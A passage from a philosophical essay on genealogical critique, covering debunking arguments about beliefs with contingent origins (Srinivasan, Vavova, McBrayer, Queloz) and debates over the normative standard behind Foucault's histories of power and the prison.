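Foucault could have left that out. The genealogist's work on documents, mixed ancestry and changes of purpose doesn't depend on it, and his own research often omits it. In lectures from the early 1970s he compared two ways of settling a dispute in Greek literature. In the *Iliad*, Menelaus accuses Antilochus of cheating in a chariot race and challenges him to deny it on oath, although Achilles had posted an observer at the turning point. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, a shepherd's testimony reveals who Oedipus is. The Greeks' ways of establishing the truth changed over time, but whether Antilochus cheated doesn't depend on which one they used. A summary of *Lessons on the will to know*, Foucault's first course at the Collège de France, includes the question of who will now dare to speak of a sceptical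 Foucault.

That is too confident, because Foucault did not simply abandon the theme. Faubion (2015), in *James Faubion on the Will to Know*, points out that Foucault later described his work as less about truth than about "truth effects", and that he kept returning to the will to truth. But a historian can study the effects of treating a statement as true without denying that some statements are true. A servant accused of theft can lose her job even if she is innocent, and a historian who describes her dismissal still needs to find out whether she stole anything.

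A history written from a particular standpoint can still be true or false. A cook and a guest may describe the same dinner differently, one recalling a shortage of eggs and the other a quarrel over politics, and both may be accurate. But if they disagree about how many people were at the table, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, Foucault's standpoint explains why he asked where historians came from, but his answer can still be wrong. He said that they wrote for the common people, and Ranke's lectures to a king are evidence against this.

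## Does a contingent history give a reason to doubt a belief?

When a genealogist correctly explains how people came to hold a belief, those people may be unmoved, because she has not discussed whether the belief is true. Or they may begin to doubt it. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), calls their worry "genealogical anxiety". Her earliest example is the Greek thinker Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. He implied that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies only because they had human bodies themselves.

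Xenophanes did not show that the gods look different from how the Greeks pictured them, so any reason for doubt his remark gives the Greeks must be less direct. Whether it gives them one depends on what exactly is wrong with how they came by their belief.

### Three meanings of "contingent"

Someone who calls a belief contingent may mean only that it might never have arisen. Or they may mean that the people who hold it would think otherwise if they had grown up elsewhere, or that what caused the belief had nothing to do with whether it is true. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have very different consequences.

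In the eighteenth century many people in the dairy counties of England believed that anyone who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, was safe from smallpox. The belief might never have arisen, since it depended on people milking cows by hand and catching the disease from them. A milkmaid who had grown up in London would probably never have heard of it. But country people believed it because they had seen that milkmaids who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox. If cowpox had given no protection, they would probably have noticed. Edward Jenner tested the belief in 1796 and found that it was correct.

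Gardeners in England and Ireland traditionally planted potatoes on Good Friday. The date depends on the moon and ranges from 20 March to 23 April, so it has very little to do with frost. A gardener who plants on Good Friday may get an excellent crop, but the tradition gives him no reason to expect one. Srinivasan calls a cause of this kind "alethically indifferent", from the Greek word for truth, meaning that we have no independent reason to think it tends to produce true beliefs about the matter in question.

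This is the only one of the three claims that directly threatens a belief's justification, and it would do so even if the belief were not contingent in either of the other ways. If every human brain were bound to see faces in the clouds, that would be no evidence that clouds have faces. Most of what Foucault asks genealogists to collect, such as accidents, miscalculations and Plato's near miss in Syracuse, shows only that something might never have arisen.

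Upbringing matters mainly as a clue to whether a belief depends on the evidence. In *The Archimedean Urge* (2015), Srinivasan points out that she believes Paris is the capital of France because someone taught her so, and she still knows it. Her teachers had learned it, directly or indirectly, from people in a position to know. Upbringing is more worrying when two groups have the same evidence but disagree, each believing what its own teachers believed, because their beliefs may then depend on the teaching instead of the evidence.

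### The genetic fallacy

Many philosophers would reply that none of this is relevant, because a belief's origin has no bearing on its truth. In 1934 Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel called two mistakes the "genetic fallacy". According to Srinivasan, one was to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as philosophers did when they worked out how "primitive" man must have founded a language or a government. The other was to think that the history of a science or an institution could replace an analysis of its structure. Philosophers now mostly use the name for the related mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false merely from its origin.

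The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach similarly separated the context of discovery, or how someone came to a theory, from the context of justification, or what supports it, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Srinivasan reports that he seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin". He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and wrote the book in Istanbul. She adds that if Reichenbach was right, this story has no philosophical interest.

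Teachers of logic like to illustrate the genetic fallacy with the chemist August Kekulé, who is supposed to have dreamt of a snake eating its own tail and concluded that the benzene molecule is a ring. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, agrees that it would be silly to object to Kekulé's later experiments because the idea came from a dream. But he denies that origins are always irrelevant, and even says that there is no such thing as a genetic fallacy. If you draw a marble from an urn in which 90 percent of the marbles are white, you have good reason to think it is white before you look. Similarly, if you learn that a belief came from a source that is right 90 percent of the time, you have good reason to think the belief is true.

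McBrayer is right about the urn, but he goes too far in abolishing the fallacy. The person with the marble reasons from what she knows is in the urn as well as from where the marble came from. People who commit the fallacy point out that a belief came from a dream, a priest or an enemy without asking how often such a source is right or whether the belief has other support.

Nietzsche wrote on both sides of the question. In *The Dawn* (1881) he said that atheists once had to refute every proof of God's existence and then worry that someone would find a better one, whereas now they need only explain how the belief arose. But in a part he added to *The Gay Science* in 1887, he conceded, as Sluga points out, that the fact that a morality grew out of error doesn't settle its value. He compared morality to a medicine, which can help patients whether they think about it scientifically or superstitiously.

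These passages conflict less than they seem to, because God's existence is a matter of truth and the comparison with medicine is about value. In the eighteenth century Edward Stone tried willow bark on fevers partly because willows grow in damp places, where he thought fevers began. His theory was wrong, but the bark worked. The concession means that Nietzsche's story about resentful slaves can't show on its own that humility is bad for us. He would also have to show what humility does to people who practise it.

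### What to do with a source that proves worthless

The cause of a belief is often also the reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also good evidence for it. If he found out that he had misremembered the name, he would lose some of his justification.

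To explain how such a discovery can affect a belief, McBrayer gives the example of a driver who thinks her tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend tests the gauge and finds it accurate, she has more reason to trust it than before. If he finds that someone has cut the wire and the needle moves at random, she has lost her reason for thinking the tank is full, but she has not gained a reason for thinking it is empty. Philosophers say that this discovery undercuts her belief. She would have a reason to think the tank was empty only if the gauge worked backwards, reading "full" when there was no petrol.

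A debunking argument claims that a belief lacks justification because of how it was caused. Such an argument usually shows that the cause of the belief is unrelated to whether it is true, just as the reading on a gauge with a cut wire is unrelated to what the gauge should measure. People often treat the argument as evidence that the belief is false, as if the gauge were running backwards. A calculation with invented numbers can show the difference.

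Suppose a visitor to a village thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a Roman well lies under the church, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. He then learns that the villagers all believe in the well. He thinks they would be three times as likely to believe in it if it existed as if it didn't, so he multiplies the odds by three:

1 to 9 × 3 = 3 to 9, or 25 percent

In the county archive, the visitor finds a letter in which an innkeeper admits that he made up the story of the well in 1890 to attract tourists. The visitor concludes that the villagers would be equally likely to believe the story whether or not there was a well, so he removes the factor of three and returns to 10 percent. He has no reason to go down to zero, because the innkeeper did not know what was under the church and could have been right by luck.

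Suppose the visitor then learns of a radar survey whose result is nine times as likely if there is a well as if there isn't. The odds of a well become 9 to 9, or 50 percent. If he had still counted the villagers' belief as evidence, they would have been 27 to 9, or 75 percent. So the innkeeper's letter matters, but the well is still five times as probable as the visitor thought when he arrived.

This kind of argument matters only if it removes evidence that people were relying on. McBrayer discusses Joseph Bulbulia's argument that belief in gods would be widespread whether or not there were any, so its popularity is no evidence for it. McBrayer accepts the reasoning but calls it a hollow victory, because almost no believer gives popularity as a reason. But in Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, an Epicurean argues that the gods must exist because all peoples agree that they do, and Bulbulia's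 argument would be a good reply to him.

McBrayer also claims that if a belief's cause is not part of the evidence for it and has no connection with its truth or falsehood, learning about the cause should make no difference. This seems wrong in a case he borrows from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. McBrayer himself says that unless you know some history, you should stop being sure. A better explanation is that you had been treating your confidence as evidence. Most people can't remember where they learned about Waterloo. They assume they wouldn't feel so sure of it if they hadn't read or heard it somewhere reliable, and learning about the pill undermines that assumption.

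### Srinivasan's case against debunking

The innkeeper example is an easy case for the debunker because everyone agrees that innkeepers are poor guides to Roman archaeology. Debunkers usually have larger targets, such as morality, religion or metaphysics. They argue that our beliefs about these subjects came from evolution or culture, and that neither tends to produce true beliefs about them. Srinivasan doubts that anyone can conclude from this charge of alethic indifference that we don't know what we thought we knew.

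The debunker needs a principle to explain how indifference to truth undermines a belief. One candidate is that you know something only if you would not have believed it had it been false. But if you were a brain in a vat, fed all the experiences of an ordinary life by a computer, you would still believe that you weren't one. So by this principle you don't know that you aren't. As Srinivasan explains, it seems to follow that you don't even know you have hands. Few debunkers want to accept that, since they claim to know a good deal about evolution or history.

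Srinivasan thinks the debunkers' best argument relies on a principle called safety. A belief is safe if you could not easily have ended up with a false belief by using the same method. Her class handout *Genealogy of Belief* (2015) gives the example of Johnny, who guesses that 9 + 8 = 17. His answer is right, but he doesn't know that 9 + 8 = 17, because he could easily have guessed this sum or a similar one wrong. The debunker says that our moral beliefs are like Johnny's guess. Even if our culture happens to have given us true ones, a slightly different history would have given us false ones, and we would have felt just as sure of them. The debunker concludes that we don't have moral knowledge, because knowledge requires safety.

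Srinivasan objects that this argument begs the question, because it depends on how the debunker describes the method used to form the belief. Her example is her own feminism. A critic says that her method is to believe whatever her political education taught her, so a different education would have led her to opposite conclusions. She replies that she reflected on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, whereas people who believe in male superiority rely on a false ideology. The critic will say that she has to assume feminism is true to call her method better, but he also has to assume that her beliefs aren't knowledge in order to treat the two methods as the same.

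The same difficulty comes up in debates about religion. Some psychologists think that belief in gods comes from a mental mechanism for detecting other agents, which is over-sensitive because our ancestors were safer if they sometimes mistook the wind for a predator. McBrayer asks whether this mechanism is reliable. It does very well if we count all the times it leads us to believe that another person is nearby, but it seems to do badly if we count only beliefs in gods, goblins and fairies. The second count assumes that most of these beings don't exist.

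Srinivasan is right that, in general, there is no neutral way to choose a description of how a belief was formed, but a historian can sometimes find out how a particular person came to believe something. One woman may have become a feminist after three colleagues told her separately about the same manager. Another may repeat what her parents said at dinner and be unable to give an example. We can see that they used different methods without first deciding whether feminism is true. Srinivasan's objection is strongest when both sides have thought carefully about the same evidence and still disagree.

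Srinivasan also argues that the debunker's principle undermines itself. Beliefs about knowledge depend on culture and education as much as beliefs about morality do. She remarks that people are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they have recently studied philosophy at Oxford. If contingent beliefs of this kind are unjustified, so is belief in the principle, and the debunker can't use it as a premise. His conclusion may still be true, but he can give us no reason to accept it.

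In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan warns that this reply may not be enough for those of us who accept the debunker's premises. Ancient sceptics drew unwelcome conclusions from premises their opponents accepted, without claiming to know those premises themselves. If we already believe that knowledge requires safety and that our moral beliefs are unsafe, we have a problem even if the debunker has no position of his own.

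Srinivasan thinks that anyone who wants to keep her moral beliefs and explain why the debunker is wrong must believe that she happens to have had the kind of history that leads people to the truth. Srinivasan calls this "genealogical luck", and some of it is easy to accept. William Paley, who argued that the design of living things proved the existence of a designer, died four years before Charles Darwin was born. We are luckier than Paley because we have Darwin's evidence, which would probably have changed Paley's mind.

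The question is harder when more evidence would not settle the disagreement. Srinivasan doubts that she could persuade a sincere Catholic theologian by argument alone that homosexuality is permissible. He may be as intelligent and honest as she is. All she can say is that homosexuality is permissible, that she believes it is, and that she must therefore be the lucky one. She thinks a person can be justified in reasoning this way, but admits that it won't help anyone who has lost confidence in the belief, because that person can no longer use it as a premise.

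She also sees that people have claimed this sort of luck to justify ruling over the supposedly unlucky. She is less troubled when Black women say that their position lets them see things about race and sex that others miss, or when workers say the same about exploitation. These cases may differ in more than who is speaking, because a worker can tell you what her job has let her see, such as how many unpaid hours people work when the inspector isn't there, and other people can check it. Luck has then given her better evidence as well as a true belief, so her position is more like ours relative to Paley than like that of someone who merely asserts that her side is right.

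### When should you revise?

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defends part of the debunker's position. She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which also depend on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

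To work out when such a discovery should matter, Vavova imagines an experiment. You watch a video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and conclude that they do. The experimenters then tell you that half the videos contained hidden images that made people misread the data, and that they can't tell you which kind you saw. There is now an even chance that you misjudged the evidence, so you can't rely on that same judgement to show that you didn't. It would be foolish to argue that pets obviously do help, that you believe they do, and that you must therefore have seen a harmless video.

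Vavova turns this into a rule. If you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should become less confident of it or correct for the error however you can. By "independent" she means setting aside the disputed belief and the arguments for it while you assess how likely you are to be wrong. Cohen thought Harvard trained philosophers as well as Oxford did. If there is a fact of the matter, one school was leading its students into error, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have become less sure. He could have kept his view if he had known, for instance, that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was so charismatic that students agreed with him about everything, while his own teachers were dull.

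Vavova deliberately limits her rule to cases where there is positive evidence of error. The mere possibility that you are a brain in a vat is not evidence that you are one, but you would have such evidence if a friend with the right equipment told you that she had tossed a coin last night to decide whether to put you in a vat. A stronger rule would require you to give up a belief unless you had independent reason to think that you were *not* mistaken. Vavova agrees with White that this would lead to general scepticism, because nobody can set aside all her beliefs at once to check them.

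White suspects that Cohen is really bothered by disagreement, and that Oxford's influence adds nothing to the worry. Vavova answers that we would have the same worry if nobody disagreed. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone on earth into the same opinion, anyone who discovered this would have an excellent reason to reconsider that opinion.

Her rule also largely avoids self-defeat, because it doesn't count against every belief with a contingent history and so doesn't automatically count against itself. It would do so only if there were independent reason to think that the philosophers who accept it are mistaken. Srinivasan might say there is, since views on such questions also vary with where people studied.

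The two philosophers disagree more clearly about moral cases. In one of Srinivasan's examples, you learn that your friend Robert, whose judgement you have always trusted, thinks that homosexuality is immoral. You argue for a long time and neither of you changes the other's mind. Srinivasan thinks you should conclude that his judgement is impaired on this subject, even though your only reason for thinking so is that homosexuality is not immoral. Under Vavova's rule, you could not use that reason. Without it, you know only that two sensible people disagree, and you may have to become less sure of a correct belief.

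Srinivasan's answer seems better in Robert's case, but a bigot could say the same about you. Vavova's rule at least requires both of you to look for other evidence. You might find that Robert grew up in a family that threw out a gay son and has never discussed the subject with anyone who disagreed. That would be some evidence about whose judgement is distorted, and a stranger with no opinion on the moral question could weigh it.

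A person may also worry about the origin of a belief without having enough reason to give it up. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) calls these "gray cases" and argues that learning what influenced a belief can still give people a practical reason to act. One obvious response is to look at the evidence again. Cohen could have reread the Harvard arguments and tried to imagine that his own teachers had written them.

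### Thin evidence and filtered evidence

The same discovery about a belief's origin can be serious for one person and trivial for another. McBrayer points out that the Waterloo pill gives a historian of the Napoleonic wars little reason to doubt her belief, since she has read the dispatches and walked over the battlefield. Someone who knows no history should stop being sure, but he can look up the answer in a few seconds. The discovery is most serious for people who believe something on thin evidence and have no easy way to get more.

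Table-turning is a good example. In 1853 people all over Britain sat round tables with their hands on top and felt the tables move, and some of them thought spirits were responsible. The physicist Michael Faraday placed layers of card, lightly stuck together, between the sitters' hands and the table. When the table moved, he found that the upper cards had slid further than the lower ones, so the hands had pushed the table. The sitters sincerely thought they were only pressing down.

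Faraday had explained away the table's movement, which was some people's only reason for believing in spirits, but he had not proved that there were no spirits. If a sitter had other grounds for his belief, Faraday's experiment with the cards did not address them, and a critic would have to examine them separately. It would be unreasonable to go on believing in the spirits at the table just because Faraday's argument was not logically conclusive, since hardly any argument about what happens in the world is.

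Debunkers sometimes forget that people can have more than one source of evidence for a belief. In Srinivasan's example, Mary, who tells the truth exactly half the time, says that Liz is in Hawaii. On Mary's word alone, the chance that Liz is there is 50 percent, but if you have just seen Liz in Oxford, it is much lower. Similarly, showing that culture is an unreliable guide to morality does not show how probable a particular moral belief is, because the believer may have other reasons for it. The debunker will reply that these reasons also came from culture, but must then argue this for each case.

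Sometimes the evidence is genuine, but someone has chosen which parts of it other people see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company claims that its fertiliser increases the wheat harvest. A field trial has a 0.6 chance of supporting the claim if the claim is true, and a 0.3 chance if it is false. A farmer who hears that a trial supported the claim, and knows that it was the only trial, should count the result as two-to-one evidence, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. If he began with even odds, he should now think there is a 67 percent chance that the fertiliser works.

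Now suppose he discovers that the company ran five separate trials and planned to publish one supportive result if it got any. What he has really learned is that at least one trial in five was supportive. If the claim is true, the chance that all five would fail to support it is 0.4 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.01. If it is false, the chance is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.17. The weight of the evidence is therefore:

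(1 − 0.4⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.7⁵) = 0.990 ÷ 0.832 ≈ 1.19

The result favours the fertiliser by about 1.19 to one instead of two to one, so the farmer's confidence that it works falls from 67 percent to 54. If the company had run twenty trials, one supportive result would be almost no evidence, because the company could expect to get one whether or not the fertiliser worked.

Nobody in this story has faked anything, and the published trial may have used excellent methods. To find the problem, the farmer has to know the history of how the trial reached him, since reading it more carefully would not reveal it. But he would be wrong to dismiss the fertiliser on that basis, because he could ask for the other four trials. If none of them supported the claim, the five together would count almost five to one against it. If two of them did, the five would favour it by about 2.6 to one, which is more than he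 gave it when he had seen only one trial.

### Practices that depend on their past

Genealogists write about beliefs, but also about practices and concepts, which are neither true nor false. Queloz (2018) argues in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons* that a history can still give people reasons for or against these practices and concepts. The clearest cases are practices whose claimed authority depends on how they began. An election result has authority because people voted in a certain way, so evidence that someone stuffed the ballot boxes counts directly against it. Similarly, Lorenzo Valla did not commit the genetic fallacy when he showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery, because the popes who cited it had made its origin part of their case.

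Queloz applies the same reasoning to liberalism. Some of its defenders say that it won because people gradually came to see what reason requires. If a historian finds that liberalism's success owed more to wars and trade, those defenders lose that argument, but the finding doesn't weaken the position of a liberal who supports free speech because she has seen what censors do.

Most practices don't depend on their past in this way. Queloz calls a practice "rationally contingent" if the best explanation of why people follow it gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The seven-day week is an example. The Romans long had an eight-day market cycle, and the history of how Europe came to have a seven-day week doesn't show that seven is better, but that is no reason to give it up. A belief is different because it aims at the truth. If the visitor to the village found he had no more reason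 to believe in the well than to disbelieve in it, he should stop telling people it is there.

A history can also give a reason by showing what a practice was for. Suppose a library has forbidden ink since 1920, and an old minute book shows that the librarian wanted to protect some medieval manuscripts. If the manuscripts are still in the reading room, the readers have learned a good reason to use pencils. If the library moved the manuscripts to another building in 1985, that reason no longer applies, though the library may have found a new one since. As Nietzsche warned about punishment, a practice's first purpose need not be its present one.

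Queloz takes this difficulty seriously and discusses an objection that Nicholas Smyth made in 2017 to several histories of morality, including Philip Kitcher's. In Kitcher's account, morality helped groups of about 50 to 150 people get along when anyone you cheated today would probably have to deal with you again tomorrow. Smyth argued that most of us no longer live like that, so the account can't show what morality does for us now.

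Queloz's solution is to start from needs that people have in any society, such as the need to get reliable information from one another. Edward Craig explained the concept of knowledge in this way, as a means of picking out good informants. Such an account supports a practice only if the need really is that general and the practice still meets it, and both are claims about the present that need checking. Queloz adds that the old conditions may survive in parts of a modern society, such as families and football clubs. A player who cheats his teammates, for example, will probably have to face them again soon.

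## What can a genealogy do if it does not refute?

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault describes the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 1780s. Its cells form a ring around a central tower and are lit from behind, so a guard in the tower can see each prisoner. The prisoners can't tell whether he is watching, so they begin to watch themselves. Foucault thinks that schools and hospitals came to manage people in similar ways, and he calls the result a "disciplinary society". He doesn't argue that such a society is unjust, and as with most practices, its history alone couldn't settle the question. His readers may finish the book feeling that someone ought to do something, without being able to say why.

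### Why resist?

The philosopher Nancy Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, put the objection as a question: "Why is struggle preferable to submission?" She admired Foucault's history, which she thought showed that power works through everyday practices, such as how a teacher seats a class, as well as through governments and employers, so people who want to change society have to change those practices too. But a description of power gives no reason to oppose it without some standard for judging it, and she couldn't find Foucault's.

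Foucault said in interviews that he studied power in military terms, as struggle and submission, instead of asking whether it was legitimate. Fraser replies that such terms can't justify anyone's preference for one side. A description of a struggle can show who is winning without showing who deserves to win. Foucault's description doesn't even identify the sides clearly, because he denies that power is something some people own and others lack.

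Perhaps Foucault had rejected only the liberal standard, that rulers must respect people's rights, and was using a new one. Fraser found no clue to what the new standard was. When she asked what was wrong with the society he described, what came to mind was that it violates people's dignity and autonomy by treating them merely as things to manage. These ideas come from Kant and are closely related to liberal rights. But Foucault says that talk of rights helps to hide how modern power works, so he can't openly rely on these ideas.

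Lorenzini reports that Habermas later called Foucault's genealogy "cryptonormative". He meant that Foucault presents it as pure description while relying on hidden value judgements. Similarly, a manager might present a report on the canteen as factual but call lunch breaks "lost time" throughout.

Fraser traces the confusion to Foucault's use of the word "power" for too many things. The word covers both the rules that make an activity possible, such as those for what counts as a scientific claim, and forcing information out of people. Every society needs some rules, so it makes little sense to object to them just because they constrain us, but it doesn't follow that every society needs forced confessions.

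### A minimum of domination

Foucault eventually drew a distinction of this kind in an interview in January 1984, a few months before he died. He said that he had not always been clear about power. He now used the word for any attempt to influence what other people do, and "domination" for relations that have become so rigid that the weaker side can hardly ever reverse them. His example was marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, get money out of him or refuse him sex, but none of this changed who was in charge. Foucault thought that people would always exercise power over one another and should try to do so with "a minimum of domination".

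Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, argues that Foucault's standard was always to minimize domination and that he stated it openly. Foucault's critics missed it because they were looking for a positive ideal with a philosophical justification, whereas he had named an evil to reduce. On this reading, domination comes in degrees and can be the lesser evil, as when people hold a man down to prevent a rape.

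Freyenhagen also explains how writing history could help. Some relations are hard to change partly because people assume that nobody can change them. If a firm's employees think the manager's decisions are beyond question, they won't question them, which makes his position safer. A historian may weaken that assumption by showing that managers acquired this authority only ten years ago, after a strike failed. Such a history would help a prisoner in chains less, because he can't leave whatever he believes.

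This answers Fraser better than anything she could have found in 1981, three years before the interview, but the standard is still incomplete. The relation between a judge and the parties to a lawsuit is rigid, because the parties can't change places with the judge, yet most of them wouldn't want a court where the richer party could do so. Anyone who applies Foucault's standard therefore has to say which rigid relations are bad, and why. Freyenhagen replies that people who demand a foundation take a particular view of philosophy for granted. That reply may satisfy readers who already dislike domination, but a prison governor who thinks inmates should have no means of resisting him would want an argument.

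### Does a genealogist have to judge?

In *Two uses of genealogy*, Colin Koopman thinks that Foucault's critics expect genealogy to do something it was never meant to do. He contrasts Foucault with the English philosopher Bernard Williams, whose *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) is a vindicatory genealogy, one that supports what it explains. Like Edward Craig in his account of knowledge, Williams starts from people's need for reliable information. This need gives people in an imaginary society a reason to value careful observation and honest reports. Williams then turns to real history, including how the Greeks came to tell the truth about the distant past, and concludes that we can value truthfulness for its own sake with a good conscience.

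Koopman objects that Williams vindicates truthfulness through an argument about what every society needs, which a philosopher could work out without historical research, while the historical chapters show at most why some people once valued truthfulness. In his view, a genealogist can prove only that the present "need not be the way that it is". Koopman is right that the vindication rests on the argument about needs rather than on the history. But he also says that truth could be valuable in itself only if it had no history, and this seems wrong. Friends who met through a mix-up over a train seat can still value their friendship for its own sake.

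According to Koopman, Foucault asks how something became a problem and how people came to see certain things as solutions, without supporting or attacking the practices he studies. Foucault said his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous". He asks how anyone came to expect a punishment to reform people, whereas most people who discuss prisons want to know how to make them reform offenders better. He leaves it to others to decide what to do.

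This makes Foucault consistent, but calling something "dangerous" is already a judgement, because a thing is dangerous only if it threatens something that matters. Koopman also takes Fraser to be accusing Foucault of the genetic fallacy, but her main question was which values he relied on. That question would arise even if he had drawn no conclusions from origins.

Saar offers an explanation of why readers immediately understood *Discipline and Punish* as an attack on present institutions. He thinks a genealogy is a kind of history, a kind of critique and a kind of writing, and that understanding how it works requires looking at all three. As history, it deals with things that seemed to have no past, such as madness. But he accepts that a thing doesn't lose value just because it could have been otherwise, so he thinks the critique comes largely from describing the thing's development in terms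 of power and submission.

The writing matters because the exaggeration Biebricher noted makes the history dramatic. Foucault opens his book with the execution of Robert-François Damiens, who had stabbed Louis XV and was pulled apart by horses in 1757. He then gives the daily timetable of a Paris prison for young offenders from some eighty years later. He also writes for the people he is writing about. According to Saar, a genealogist hopes that readers will recognise themselves in the story, see that they don't have to be like this and no longer want to be.

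This explains how a book can turn people against prisons without arguing against them. It doesn't show that those people are right, since an advertiser can also make people dislike what they are. Saar admits that after more than twenty years of debate, nobody had settled what standard the critic should use.

### People who refused

In a late essay on the Enlightenment, Foucault wrote that critique would find in the contingent history that made us "the possibility of no longer being, doing, or thinking what we are". Most of his defenders take this to mean that history makes change possible but doesn't commit anyone to it. Lorenzini thinks they concede too much. His own term is "possibilising genealogy", which shows that people have been, and could be, different from how they are.

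Lorenzini observes that Foucault's histories of power also include many people who resisted it. Foucault lectured on the Nu-pieds, who rebelled in Normandy in 1639, on medieval mystics who challenged the authority of priests, and on patients diagnosed with hysteria who frustrated their doctors. He called resistance to being led in a certain way "counter-conduct". These cases are better evidence than a general remark that everything is contingent, because they show people actually living or acting differently.

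Lorenzini also claims that readers take on a commitment when they learn from such a history that a form of power their predecessors fought still governs them. They become part of a "we" that includes those predecessors and ought to carry on the struggle in some form. On this view, Foucault answers Fraser by showing readers that they ought to act, even though he can't tell them exactly what to do.

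One difficulty is that neo-Nazis could write a history in which the defeated Nazis are the "we". Lorenzini replies that this wouldn't be a possibilising genealogy, because their "we" is fixed in advance and excludes other people, whereas Foucault's stays open. But many open groups have also resisted things that were worth keeping. From 1853 English law required parents to have their babies vaccinated against smallpox, and magistrates fined parents who refused and sent some to prison. In March 1885 tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Leicester. Anyone could join them, and they opposed both doctors and magistrates, a very clear case of knowledge joined to power in Foucault's sense.

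A mother who reads about the march today learns that people can defy medical authority, but this doesn't commit her to refusing vaccines for her own children, or even to thinking that the marchers were right. She would first have to judge whether the law had wronged them badly enough to outweigh the children it saved. Lorenzini grants that genealogists make an ethical and political choice about what to study before they begin. The commitment he describes probably comes more from that choice, and from similar convictions in the reader, than from the history.

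### What concepts do

Srinivasan argues that some genealogists are mainly concerned with what our beliefs and concepts do, not whether they are true or apt. Her examples include the historian Samuel Moyn, who connects the rise of human rights in the 1970s with the needs of powerful states. He thinks the idea helped them justify intervening in former colonies, and that it also allowed inequality to grow because it required only that everyone have enough. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having transformed the world.

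Srinivasan answers that Moyn doesn't blame the idea of human rights when he says it spread partly because it was useful to the powerful, whatever its sincere supporters intended. A historian could test this by checking whether governments appealed to human rights when they wanted to intervene but not when the offender was an ally. Even if they did, a prisoner freed after an Amnesty International campaign has good reason to value the idea.

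Genealogists can also help people change their concepts. Srinivasan calls this "worldmaking", changing the world by changing how we represent it. If particular people and institutions made a concept what it is, others may be able to remake it. She mentions the feminist campaign for the concept of marital rape. An English legal treatise published in 1736 stated that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and English courts did not finally reject this rule until 1991. Campaigners had to persuade people to describe as a crime what police and judges had treated as part of marriage.

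New words are not enough, however. The people who benefit from the old description also have to accept the new one, and an institution can adopt new language without changing much. A company may start calling its cleaners "hygiene colleagues" without raising their pay. Srinivasan also warns that the method isn't exclusive to the left, and that the most successful worldmakers of the time may be on the right. So worldmaking explains how a genealogy can have practical effects without refuting anything, but people still need another reason to prefer one concept to another.

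Srinivasan doubts that the best worldmakers start from such a reason. She suggests they are often more like prophets, who describe the world as they see it, and cites the feminist legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon as an example. She may be right about how worldmakers succeed, but false prophets have also won many followers, so success does not show that a worldmaker's description is true.

### From "need not exist" to "should be replaced"

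*Discipline and Punish*, Foucault's genealogy of the prison, gives good evidence that imprisonment need not have become the usual punishment for serious crime. Many French reformers of the late eighteenth century distrusted prisons and wanted a different penalty for each kind of offence. Yet by the time of the 1810 penal code, detention had become the main punishment between a fine and death. To conclude that we could do without prisons now, a critic also needs the premise that something else would work. Earlier French courts sent fewer people to prison partly because they could have them whipped, branded or hanged.

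The claim that prisons do harm needs evidence about their effects and a standard for what counts as harm. Foucault cites an 1831 speech in which a French deputy said that 38 percent of people who left the large central prisons were convicted again. This figure doesn't show that prison made them worse. If 38 percent of similar offenders who stayed out of prison had also reoffended, prison would have made no difference to the rate, and if 50 percent had, prison would have lowered it.

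Foucault also has another kind of harm in mind, since he says that the milder punishments interfered with people more than torture had. As Freyenhagen explains, courts punished far more people than before, and prisons tried to change prisoners' characters instead of avenging their crimes. But interfering more is not the same as doing more harm, and almost anyone would choose the Paris timetable over what happened to Damiens. A critic who calls the timetable harmful needs a further premise, such as that remaking a person's character without his consent is wrong. That premise is very close to the idea of autonomy that Fraser suspected Foucault of relying on.

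Foucault hoped that prisoners would supply the standard. In 1971 he helped found the Groupe d'information sur les prisons, which collected inmates' accounts of prison conditions. According to one of its texts, in Ill Will's *Attacking Prison Society*, the people under inquiry should themselves "formulate what is intolerable". Prisoners, like psychiatric patients, are valuable witnesses to the institution that holds them. But they can't supply the whole standard, because the widow of a murdered man may find it intolerable that his killer is free.

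A critic who says that prisons should be replaced has to compare them with a particular alternative. If she wants courts to fit burglars with electronic tags instead of locking them up, she needs to know how many tagged burglars would break into houses again, and how to weigh those burglaries against the harm that prison does. She should also ask whether courts would start tagging people they used to let off with a warning. Foucault raised a similar worry in a lecture in Montreal in 1976, that alternatives to prison might spread its methods through the rest of society. His history of the prison can't prove that they will, but it gives reformers a good reason to check.

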